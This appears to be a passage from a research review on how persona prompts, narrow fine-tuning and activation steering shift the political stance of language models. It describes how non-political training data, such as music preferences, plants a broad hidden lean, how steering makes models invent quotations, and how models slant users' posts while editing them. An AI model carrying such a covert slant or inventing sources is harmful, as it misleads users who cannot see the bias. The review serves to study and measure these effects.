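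Fu and colleagues came closer to the missing case, in which the model has a profile and the request names no side. They used system prompts to give five models left-wing, centrist and religious conservative personas from the Pew typology. The models wrote commentaries of up to 200 words on invented news items with evidence for both sides. One item reported that stricter air-quality rules had been followed by 22% more new investment in renewable energy projects and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers.

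The personas substantially changed the stance of the commentaries, but they had little effect on how far a user's opinion or identity then shifted it. As an invented example on the study's scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), suppose a conservative persona moves a commentary from −2 to +4, and a left-wing user shifts either version two points to the left. The commentary ends at +2 with the persona and −4 without it. A developer therefore can't rely on a persona prompt, even a centrist one, to stop a model from mirroring its users.

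These commentaries are only weak evidence of stance leakage, because the prompt asked the models to "Provide an opinion on the given news article", and a model given a conservative persona would be expected to give a conservative opinion.

Editing is a stricter test. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit. The bias is the difference:

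**bias = score of the edited post − score of the original post**

For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the researchers added one of six political sentences to the system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and also tested the original prompt without one. The model's edits shifted with the sentence, even though the prompt still included the instruction to preserve the meaning. With more liberal sentences, the edits grew more favourable to Hillary Clinton and less favourable to Donald Trump. The model's usual push in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the sentence became more conservative.

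This is a clear case of stance leakage, because the user wants her own post better written and the profile gives the model no reason to change her view. But the evidence comes from only one small model and six topics, and the researchers ran the test mainly to check that their scoring method worked.

In their main experiment, which used no personas, the opinion a model gave when asked for a statement correlated at only 0.41 with the bias in its edits, across models and topics. Models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. A steered model's stated opinions may predict its edits even less well than its multiple-choice answers predict its open answers.

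A moral profile in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour on a later task, though not always in the direction its author intended. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models prompted to put avoiding harm first donated 39% less than models prompted to put loyalty first. Many people would expect the opposite, since giving to others is a common way to reduce harm.

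None of these experiments had a model write a full essay, op-ed or letter without telling it which side to take. Posts and 200-word commentaries leave little room for balance. With more space, a model might include the other side's case, or it might build a longer argument on a slanted opening. The short texts don't show which is more common.

### Left and right profiles

In questionnaires, right-wing and authoritarian personas often seem to shift models' answers more than their opposites do. Bernardelle and colleagues found that models responded more strongly to right-authoritarian labels than to left-libertarian ones. In the 12-persona study, the strongest economic-right persona moved models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the strongest economic-left one.

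Bućan and colleagues explain this by where the models start. Most begin on the left, so a right-wing persona has further to move them. Models given the left-wing persona ended 8 points from the left extreme, while those given the right-wing persona ended 11 points from the right extreme. This explanation is convincing for economics.

On the power of government, starting points can't account for how much further the authoritarian persona moved models than the libertarian one did. Models started at about 56 on a scale from 0 (full authority) to 100 (full liberty), so they had slightly more room to move toward authority. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 points, or about 90% of the way to its end, while the libertarian persona moved them 29 points, about two thirds of the way. The authoritarian text may have been more forceful (it opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation"), or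 that role may be easier for models to play consistently.

In POLI-SHIFT, cues other than instructions moved answers more in one direction than the other. Wording and premises on the pro side, which liberal biographies also favoured, moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while those on the other side moved them only 0.23. The baseline questions were worded differently, which may explain part of this gap. But the gap fits Chalkidis's finding that, in requests for information and opinions, the model moved toward the user only within limits set by its own leaning on the topic. A conservative turn of phrase may only soften a model's default, whereas an explicit instruction to be conservative can move the model far from it.

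The direction also depends on the developer and the release. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, when Grok 3 answered, it moved toward the user's side with both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservatives but gave liberals roughly centrist answers. With refusals scored as neutral, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, and comparing only these averages would miss most of the change.

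### Small and large models

Larger models generally follow a persona further on questionnaires. Bernardelle and colleagues tested seven open-weight models and found broader and more polarised shifts in the larger ones. But in *Political Plasticity*, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 shifted reliably, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 hardly moved in English. Base models failed almost completely in the steered tweets, which suggests that training to follow instructions matters at least as much as size.

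For open text, the effect of model size is harder to predict, because a more capable model may be better at following both the persona and the task. Its edits will slant more than Gemma's did if it gives more weight to the persona, and less if it gives priority to preserving the user's meaning. Repeating the editing experiment with the same persona and posts on several sizes of one model would show which happens.

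## Fine-tuning on one topic and the views it changes on others

Fine-tuning makes a set of example answers more probable. For each training question, the developer supplies an answer made up of the fragments w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss:

**loss = −[log P(w₁ | question) + log P(w₂ | question, w₁) + log P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) + …]**

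The fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's answers to the training questions. If those questions are all about economics, the model's answers about prisons don't affect the loss. But the same weights produce both sets of answers, so fine-tuning can also change what the model writes about prisons, and nothing in the training data controls how.

### Learning opinions or inferring an author

The model might learn only the opinions in the answers, for example that taxes on capital discourage investment. It would then repeat them and apply them to related subjects such as environmental regulation, but its answers about prisons should barely change.

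Alternatively, the model might infer what kind of person would write such answers, and then write as that person on every topic. Models learn from text by many authors, whose opinions on different subjects tend to be correlated, so an author's view of capital taxes helps predict the same author's view of prisons. Graham and colleagues favour this explanation and compare it to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks.

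The idea can be written as a weighted average over possible authors:

**P(reply) = P(author A) × P(reply | author A) + P(author B) × P(reply | author B) + …**

Suppose a model's text about prisons could come from a conservative economist (20%), a libertarian one (10%) or a left-wing one (70%). Their chances of arguing for longer prison sentences are 80%, 20% and 10% respectively, so the model does so 25% of the time. Training on market-friendly answers about taxes then makes the left-wing economist very unlikely. The other two keep their ratio of two to one, so the model now argues for longer prison sentences about 60% of the time, although no training answer mentioned prisons.

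A real model may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on associations the model already had. If most market-friendly authors in its original training text had been libertarians, the same 200 answers would have changed its views on prisons much less.

### The first experiments used openly political answers

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of whether fine-tuning a model on one topic changes its views on others. The researchers had GPT-4 write left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics: guns, economics, gender, immigration, race and science. They then trained GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4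 labelled the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right.

Before fine-tuning, 86% of GPT-3.5's answers about race leaned left and 3% leaned right. After fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about economics, 2% leaned left and 71% leaned right. Llama-2 moved less, and its shift depended more on the training topic. Its answers about race leaned well to the right after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers, but slightly to the left after fine-tuning on right-leaning immigration answers.

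These numbers probably overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the test prompt asked for "a response that reflects a distinct political ideology". The training changed which ideology the model chose when it had to express one, which is closer to requested slant than to stance leakage. The training answers were also plainly political, so a developer would have had some warning that the model's political views might shift.

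In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to instil finer ideological differences by training three small models toward each of five American positions, from progressive left to conservative right. The training data came from politicians' statements, party manifestos, rankings of political statements and summaries of bills. The tests included political questionnaires and a simulation in which the models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 congressional bills.

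Training separated the broad political camps much better than neighbouring positions. On the Political Compass Test, the progressive-left models scored 7.4 points to the left of the centrist ones but only about one point from the ordinary left-wing ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The co-sponsorship simulation gave a similar result for Llama-3. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), real progressive members of Congress average 0.11 and other left-wing members 0.25, while the matching versions of Llama-3 scored 0.26 and 0.28.

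This experiment suggests that small models learn a political camp's general views more easily than a precise position within it. If so, a developer who trains a model on one careful economic position may also get the camp's other views. But the experiment doesn't measure spread from one topic, since the training data covered dozens of issues and a system prompt told the models to follow their ideology.

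### Two hundred economics answers

Graham and colleagues removed the overt politics from their training answers. Asked about the best tax base, their right-leaning economist warns that taxing capital distorts investment and prefers to tax consumption, while the left-leaning one wants to tax capital income and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich. Both write in dry academic prose, and all the answers passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data.

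The researchers then asked the trained versions of GPT-4.1 about ten ideological subjects that the training data did not cover, such as criminal justice, health, education and history before 1900. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so negative shifts are rightward. Training on right-leaning answers produced a mean shift of −0.186, and training on left-leaning answers produced one of +0.168. An appendix that averages over only the ten ideological subjects gives −0.20 and +0.20.

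After right-leaning training, the shift was largest on criminal justice (−0.32) and smallest on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers to everyday questions about consumer choices, work and food also shifted, though usually less. Answers to 46 non-political control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by only −0.02 and +0.05, so the training didn't just push every answer along the judge's scale.

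Training on balanced economics answers also shifted the model's score, by −0.05. Relative to that model, which is the fairer baseline, right-leaning content shifted the score by about −0.15 and left-leaning content by about +0.25. This apparent asymmetry depends on the judge, because the two effects were −0.19 and +0.17 when Claude Sonnet 5 re-scored the same texts. All four judges' scores agreed closely on which subjects moved and in which direction.

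Datasets closer to commercial use had similar effects. Training on 62 practical business and finance answers, on questions such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, had effects of −0.135 and +0.131. Training on about 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant had an effect of +0.152, which is 90% of the left-leaning economics effect. But many American readers would immediately recognise the politics of some of these workplace answers. One tells a manager that using an employee's pronouns is a baseline expectation of respect, and another treats women's higher exit rate as a systemic problem.

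The researchers also used human-written text from think tanks. Training on 147 right-leaning answers gave −0.07, and training on 92 left-leaning ones gave +0.11. This is a weaker test of whether training on one topic changes views on others, because the material was openly political and overlapped with some of the test subjects. But it shows that the effect doesn't require text written by another model.

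Some of the changes were much stronger than a mild lean. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained economics model attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. The questions were deliberately provocative, and the academic style accounts for part of the effect. Responses to prompts about right-wing extremism were scored from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original model averaged 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40.

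Training barely changed the models' scores on a standard set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The original GPT-4.1 solved 94.6%, the right-trained model 94.1% and the left-trained model 94.5%. A company that checked only general ability before release would miss the change in the models' views.

### Five examples in a prompt, or 200 in training

If GPT-4.1 already associates market economics with conservative views before fine-tuning, showing it a few of the training answers might be enough to bring those views out. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five randomly chosen training examples in the original model's system prompt, with an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different random sets of examples.

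On economics questions that neither method had used, the prompts had nearly as much effect as training. Right-leaning prompts moved answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for training, and left-leaning prompts moved them by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning prompts had about three quarters of the effect of left-leaning training. Right-leaning prompts had almost no effect on those subjects, averaging about −0.01, compared with −0.20 for training, and on criminal justice they moved answers slightly to the left.

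A developer can use a few-shot prompt to cheaply preview how fine-tuning on one topic might shift a model's views on others, but a preview that shows no shift is weak evidence that fine-tuning won't cause one. The preview would have shown most of the left-leaning spread but almost none of the right-leaning spread. GPT-4.1's default lean may be the reason, since a few examples can reinforce a lean more easily than overturn it.

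The prompts also contain five examples, while training goes through 200 examples four times. Some of what the researchers call amplification could therefore come from the larger number of examples rather than from the change to the weights. Testing prompts with 50 or 200 examples would separate the two effects.

### Another model, and a partial remedy

The same data had a smaller effect on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Training on the right-leaning economics answers moved its texts by −0.039, and training on the left-leaning ones moved them by +0.087. The balanced answers moved them by −0.060, at least as far right as the right-leaning answers did. These results therefore show no sign that the right-leaning content affected Gemma's open text beyond the effect of training on economics in general.

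Graham and colleagues also diluted the data by adding 200 ordinary assistant answers, on topics such as coding and everyday tasks, to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning shift shrank by half, to +0.10, but remained clear on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift shrank to −0.02, with clear effects only on the environment and on science and technology. GPT-4.1 itself had written the ordinary answers, so the mixture also trained it to keep writing as before, including with its usual lean.

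Mixing in general-purpose data does not always prevent the spread to other topics. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with 52,000 general-purpose ones, and Llama-2's answers on other topics still shifted substantially. Their partisan answers were blunter and their test prompt asked for ideology, so the two results don't conflict. But a developer who relies on dilution needs to check that it has stopped the spread and preserved the intended economic view.

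### The same models on questionnaires

Graham and colleagues gave the trained models three questionnaires written by people: OpinionsQA, which contains 1,506 questions from Pew surveys; the Political Compass Test; and the 2021 edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, which has 38 statements. The OpinionsQA score here is how closely a model's answers match Democrats' answers minus how closely they match Republicans'. The Wahl-O-Mat score is the model's agreement with the FDP, Germany's market-liberal party. The table shows the questionnaire scores beside the texts.

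| Measure | Right-trained | Balanced | Original | Left-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on ten other subjects, shift (positive is left) | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.20 |
| OpinionsQA, Democratic minus Republican match | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (−10 is left) | −4.00 | −3.50 | −8.38 | −10.00 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, agreement with the FDP | 63.2% | 54.9% | 48.9% | 40.2% |

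The sizes of these shifts aren't comparable, because each measure has its own units. The Compass also leaves little room for a shift to the left, because the original model starts at −8.38 and the scale ends at −10. The left-trained model moves the full 1.62 points.

Measures with different units can be compared by where the balanced model falls between the two partisan ones. It sits 38% of the way from the right-trained model to the left-trained one in the texts, 41% on OpinionsQA, and 36% for agreement with the FDP on the Wahl-O-Mat. These figures are close, even though the Wahl-O-Mat is in German and the training data was in English. On the economic axis of the Compass, however, the balanced model is further right than the right-trained one. Someone with only the Compass scores would think the balanced dataset was the more conservative of the two. Kamal and colleagues found the same weakness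 when neutral training text moved models' Compass scores.

The open-text and fixed-choice results disagreed more when the researchers rewrote the economics training answers in the friendly style of an assistant, keeping every argument. The rewritten right-leaning set spread less than the academic one in open text, with a mean shift of −0.13 instead of −0.20, but more on all the fixed-choice tests. The model's economic score on the Compass rose to +1.38, its agreement with the FDP reached 76.6%, and its OpinionsQA score fell just below zero.

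A further test turned the open questions into choices between a left-coded and a right-coded answer. The original model picked the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the right-trained model in the academic style 42% and the one in the assistant style 33%. Compared with the academic style, the assistant style shifted views on other topics less in the written texts but more in all the fixed-choice results. This may be because a model trained on friendly explanations still hedges when it has room to, which a forced choice prevents.

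Answer order affected the results of this last test. The academic right-trained model tended to pick whichever answer came first, and the researchers had at first always put the right-coded answer first. Averaging over both orders reduced the model's shift from −0.38 to −0.27.

### How well the inferred author fits

If the model infers an author from its training data, then data with no political opinions should still change its politics, as long as the data suggests a certain kind of person. Graham and colleagues tested this with 100 short answers about music, which expressed a preference for country in one version and for hip-hop, pop and indie in the other. Averaged over the ten ideological subjects, the country-music model moved by −0.22 and the other by +0.15, about as far as the economics models. The country-music model's answers agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right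 in the German parliament.

This shift is hard to explain as the model learning opinions stated in its training data, because liking Johnny Cash implies nothing about prisons. A few phrases in the music data do express values, such as one answer's recommendation of songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", but they seem unlikely to account for such a large shift.

If the explanation is right, the same content in a different voice should also spread differently. In a parallel experiment on food safety, the researchers rewrote scientifically accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on the rewritten answers made the model more credulous about health, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and less willing to correct users' dangerous delusions. Some of this was only a change in style, because answers about hobbies and games also shifted by 0.27 on the same scale. The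 weaker correction of delusions is better evidence that the model had adopted some of the character's judgment as well as its vocabulary.

Other results fit the idea of an inferred author less well. Training on right-leaning economics also raised extremity on left-wing prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31, which would not happen if the model were writing as a consistent conservative economist. Nor does the idea explain why training on balanced answers moved Gemma's texts as far right as training on right-leaning answers did. Models were also asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Those trained on right-leaning economics chose right, clockwise or starboard slightly more often than the original model, and those trained on left-leaning economics chose them less often. An economist's views would not explain these choices, which look more like the result of a loose association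 between the political and physical meanings of "right" and "left".

The failed right-leaning prompts are also a problem for the theory. Five answers should be enough to recognise a market economist, and the prompts did reproduce most of the shift within economics. If recognising the author were enough to change the model's other views, its answers on crime should have shifted too. A defender could reply that a prompt adds a role on top of the model's usual assistant character, while training replaces part of that character. That is plausible, but it means that inferring the author is only part of the explanation.

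### Sports fans and shared neurons

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) directly tested whether training a model on sports preferences changes its political views. Terry trained one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but the results went against this prediction.

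Both models' political ratings changed in similar ways, with no consistent partisan direction. Support for gun rights and abortion rose in both. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both trained models occasionally gave 1. When Terry asked the southern model to explain a rating of 1, it sometimes defended the rating and sometimes replied that it should have said 9. He suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions in general, or may just have become less coherent.

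Models can link sports teams to politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's pattern of refusals was similar for Dallas Cowboys fans and for users who had declared themselves conservative. But that was a different model, and Terry's test is weakened by its data, in which the model names 99 different teams as its favourite. Those answers don't describe a believable person. The music answers do, which may be why they produced a clear political direction.

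A rival explanation is that political topics share some neurons (single units in the network), so training on one topic affects the others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of Chen's six topics and looked for neurons whose activity differed between the versions. About 4% of neurons differed on every topic. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a right-trained model into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected one topic.

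On this account, training on economics also changes answers about race and crime because it alters neurons that affect all three. But freezing these shared neurons during training reduced the spread by only about 20% on average, so most of it must happen some other way. The account is also compatible with the idea that the model infers an author, since it would have to represent that author somewhere. Shared neurons would explain how a change spreads between topics, but not why country music triggers it.

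### An experiment that would decide

Existing datasets mostly can't show whether a fine-tuned model is inferring an author's other views or shifting to the right in general, because either would make its answers about crime more conservative. A better test would use authors who agree on economics but disagree on other topics. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning think-tank data pools two such sources, the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative Heritage Foundation, which share many views on taxes but differ on immigration and drugs.

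Researchers could train one model on the Cato Institute's answers about taxes and another on the Heritage Foundation's, using only questions on which the two agree. If the model infers who wrote the answers, the Cato version should become more permissive about drugs and immigration and the Heritage version stricter. If training just moves the model to the right, both should become stricter by similar amounts. If the model learns only the stated opinions, neither version should change much.

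The test would need a balanced control in the same style and several training runs per dataset. Graham and colleagues trained each GPT-4.1 version once, so their error margins cover variation between prompts but not between runs. The test would also need a check that the original model can distinguish the two institutes by their writing on taxes alone. If it can't, identical results would not show whether models infer authors.

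## Steering through the model's internal activations

Activation steering shifts a model's activations along a political direction while the model writes. Unlike fine-tuning, it does not permanently change the model, so researchers can adjust its strength, reverse it or switch it off from one request to the next. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers use open-weight models, mostly ones with eight billion parameters or fewer.

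### From congressional votes to a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in the text and output a list of numbers. Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political leaning in these numbers. They asked three small models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the activations at the point where the politician's words would begin. Each politician has a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. For every head, the researchers then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts this score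 from the head's activation:

**predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …**

The x values are the head's activation, and training sets the θ values so that the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. The θ values also give the direction in which moving the activation raises the predicted score fastest.

The best probes' predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with the scores of politicians left out of training, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. The probes also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, when the models were about to write as each outlet. This suggests that the probes had picked up more than memorised voting records.

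To steer a model, Kim and colleagues changed the activations of the 16 to 96 most predictive heads each time the model wrote a fragment:

**new activation = x + α × σ × θ**

Here x is the head's original activation and θ is the probe's direction. The researchers choose the strength α, using positive values to steer toward conservative views and negative values to steer toward liberal ones. The standard deviation σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary, so heads whose activations vary more get a larger shift.

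In a simplified example, a head outputs only two numbers, 0.4 and −0.2. Its σ is 0.5 and its θ values are 0.06 and −0.08. At a strength of 20, the push adds 0.6 to the first number and −0.8 to the second, giving 1.0 and −1.0. The predicted score rises from 0.04 to 0.14, as if the model were about to write for a slightly more conservative politician.

Removing a direction takes a different formula. With θ scaled to a length of 1:

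**new activation = x − (x · θ) × θ**

The product x · θ measures how far the activation points along the direction, and the subtraction reduces that to zero. In theory, this makes the text less partisan without pushing it to either side.

Steering strengths are not comparable between studies. Gurgurov and colleagues scale their direction to a length of 1, while Kim and colleagues use the probe weights as they are, so a strength of 20 changes the activations by a different amount in each study.

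### Steered essays

Kim and colleagues had their models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, at seven steering strengths from −30 to +30. GPT-4o rated each essay on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Its ratings on a sample of 21 essays agreed closely with the average rating of ten people from across the political spectrum.

Stronger steering usually produced more slanted text, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama-2 but only 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and less so on free speech and trust in science. In Llama-2, altering attention heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.54, while altering those in the last 11 had no effect.

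The essays all began "Regarding [issue], I believe that", so the model had to give an opinion, but the prompt didn't specify which one. The essays therefore don't show whether a steered model would slant a text that could have been balanced.

In a smaller test closer to this report's question, the researchers gave Llama-2 neutral lists of facts about two events it had not seen in training, a 2023 car workers' strike and a law promoting nuclear energy, and had it write essays, statements and political opinions about them. The correlation between steering strength and the texts' slant was 0.47 for the strike and 0.48 for the law, with 21 texts on each.

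In the published examples, the unsteered text about the strike mostly repeats the facts. The left-steered text praises the workers' "solidarity and collective action", and the right-steered one is a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary. All the texts about the nuclear law support it, but the left-steered one emphasises communities harmed by pollution and the right-steered one emphasises dependence on Russia and China. Scoring only the stance on the law would not capture this difference.

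### Invented sources

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, learned a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly for 64.4% of the tweets. Given one tweet from each party, a probe on the activations at layer 18 of 32 would correctly identify the Republican one about 94% of the time. The second measure is easier to score well on, since many tweets have no partisan content, but the gap suggests that the model's activations contain more information about an author's party than its answers do.

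Tam then gave the model 150 openings to complete, such as "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". While it wrote, Tam either removed the direction or pushed the activations left or right by 15% to 30% of their size. The outputs changed in three ways:

- **Reversed stances:** on the minimum wage, the left-steered model cited the Economic Policy Institute on higher earnings for 41 million workers. The right-steered one cited the Cato Institute on a cost of $1,200 a year to the average family.
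- **Changed register:** Bernie Sanders became "a champion of the working class" in one version and "the radical left" in the other.
- **Invented quotations:** the right-steered model attributed a warning about a "massive tax increase" from public health insurance to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could not find a source for this or similar quotations.

An invented quotation can mislead readers more than a slanted adjective because it looks like evidence. Someone who asked for an essay on the minimum wage would have to check the source to discover that the person quoted never said it.

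Tam measured how well the probe separated the tweets, but did not count how often steering reversed a stance or produced an invented quotation. The only evidence that steering changed the output is a set of completions for ten prompts, which neither people nor a model judge rated. Some of them don't fit the pattern. Both the left-steered and the right-steered model opposed repealing Obamacare. The left-steered model also opposed adding seats to the Supreme Court, while the right-steered one defended it, the reverse of the parties' usual positions.

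The examples also lack completions from the unaltered model, so they can't show that steering makes the model invent things more often. The model invented a byline for the columnist Jonathan Turley even with the partisan direction removed. Steering may mainly influence whom the model quotes. For instance, the left-steered text opposed a larger Supreme Court, a position Republicans usually hold, but attributed its warning to Barack Obama, a Democrat.

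Tam also tried questions with no explicit politics. When asked for places to move to, the left-steered model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and the right-steered one recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. The steering seems to have carried into everyday advice here, but the only evidence is one printed answer per direction. Tam found no partisan effect on questions about cars and home energy.

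### One direction in three tasks

Kim and colleagues took their direction from political statements, which opinion essays resemble. Steering vectors have weak effects on tasks less like those statements, including summaries and moral verdicts. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), a separate study from the one on shared neurons, applied the same kind of direction to labelling political bias, simulating votes and rewriting text neutrally.

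The labelling task used 240 statements that GPT-4o-mini had written in the voices of 40 members of Congress. Three models labelled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label for each number of heads Zhang altered. A negative correlation means the labels moved in the opposite direction to the steering, so a model steered left called more statements conservative.

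| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Zhang explains the negative numbers as a change in point of view. If the model judges each statement relative to its own position:

**perceived lean = position of the statement − position of the model**

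Suppose a statement sits at 0 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). A model at −2 would rate it as slightly conservative, and the same model steered to −6 would rate it as strongly conservative. A left-leaning person might similarly regard a centrist newspaper as right-wing.

Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests this model represents its own leaning and the leaning of a text along the same axis. A simpler possibility is that steering left makes the word "liberal" a more likely answer, whatever the statement. Replacing the two labels with randomly assigned letters would help separate these explanations. The result also depends on how many heads are altered, since the correlation turns negative at 32 heads.

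Each of the correlations near 1 is based on only seven averages, one per steering strength, so it shows how steadily the labels moved, not how far. The movement was large for at least Llama-2 with 32 heads, where most statements were labelled conservative at −30 and liberal at +30.

In the voting task, Zhang asked the models how a liberal or a conservative would vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three models almost always chose Biden for the liberal, however strongly Zhang steered them. For the conservative, Llama 3.1's choices shifted in the expected direction, Qwen's hardly changed, and Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

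Zhang suggests that the model may represent voting along a different direction from political language, and that its training may have made it cautious about elections. The question itself probably also helps explain the small effect. Most American liberals would prefer Biden to Trump, so a right-steered model that says so is accurately predicting their preference. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the model's own preferences resist steering.

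The rewriting task is the clearest test of stance leakage because the prompt specified neutral text. Llama-2 rewrote the 240 statements at steering strengths of −30, 0 and +30, and GPT-5 labelled the results. The rewrites shifted in the direction of the steering. One original statement, from a debate about transgender rights, favoured respecting privacy and supporting all students. The left-steered version added a struggle against "systemic oppression and discrimination", while the right-steered version emphasised privacy more and then became incoherent. Zhang reports that left-steered rewrites were consistently fluent, but right-steered ones often were not.

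### Values inferred from a few survey answers

A left-right direction is too coarse for an assistant that is supposed to reflect one person's values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers those values from survey answers. One network turns the answers into a profile of 32 numbers, and another turns the profile into an intervention on Llama-3-8B, whose weights stay fixed.

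For multiple-choice questions, the system steers the model by adding a vector to its activations at layer 10. The system can also choose which questions to ask a new user. On the World Values Survey, answers to about eight questions improved accuracy by 94% as much as a full set of answers did. For unseen respondents, the steered model's positions along the main axis of variation in the steering vectors had a correlation of 0.73 with the respondents' own positions. On the World Values Survey, this axis ran roughly from secular to religious and traditional views.

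For free text, the system instead adds 16 artificial tokens to the start of the prompt. These tokens affect the activations only indirectly, so this part of the study does not directly test activation steering. Xu and colleagues used 686 people's answers to 18 questions about the world in general, and had the model write opinions on medicine, science and risk. A model judge decided which side each text took, and the researchers compared that with the person's own survey answer.

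Using the person's profile instead of an average one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The system beat the unsteered model and several persona prompts by 2.7 to 4.3 points. Most of that lead must come from something other than knowledge of the individual, such as training on other respondents' written explanations. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points where the person held the majority view, because steering sometimes changed an answer that was already correct.

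VISTA produced more natural text than persona prompts did. Models with the survey answers in their prompt recited the person's general beliefs in 77.6% of texts, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. Readers would therefore find VISTA's influence harder to notice. Xu and colleagues caution that surveys are not behaviour and leave open whether the profiles would help with concrete dilemmas.

### One direction or several

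The strongest evidence for a single political direction is that it transfers to new settings. Kim and colleagues' probes, trained only on American politicians, ranked parties in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom with correlations above 0.84. In a thesis extending that study, Zhang (2026) uses a direction learned from text to probe and steer models that process images. Zhang argues that models may link party, ideology and visual style along one shared dimension. This single dimension may partly reflect how closely Americans' views on different issues correlate.

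The correlation was weaker outside the English-speaking countries. Across 411 parties worldwide it fell to 0.53, and in some countries it was negative. A direction learned from Congress may therefore mean little in a country where parties combine economic and social views differently.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, learned separate directions for economics, foreign affairs, civil liberties and society. At layer 8 of Llama-3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 to the one for state authority, which they class as right-wing (1 means identical). Steering the model toward economic equality at that layer would therefore also have steered it toward state authority. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. Left and right statements overlap heavily in the early layers,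 so the 0.85 may partly reflect poorly learned directions.

Hu and colleagues also found that a single left-right probe classified statements well when they resembled its training data, but did worse on statements from other sources. For a developer who wants a model to be conservative only on economics, a direction learned from economic statements, using activations in the middle or later layers, is a better choice than one learned from party labels.

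Tam's results also suggest that partisanship involves more than one direction. After Tam removed the partisan direction, the completion about Bernie Sanders was neutral, but the one about public health insurance still sounded conservative and the one about Obamacare still leaned left. When Tam broke the activations at layer 18 into narrower features, five of the ten that best distinguished the parties matched partisan themes, such as voting rights. Another responded to angry rhetoric from both parties. Pushing along the combined direction might therefore change a text's tone as well as its position.

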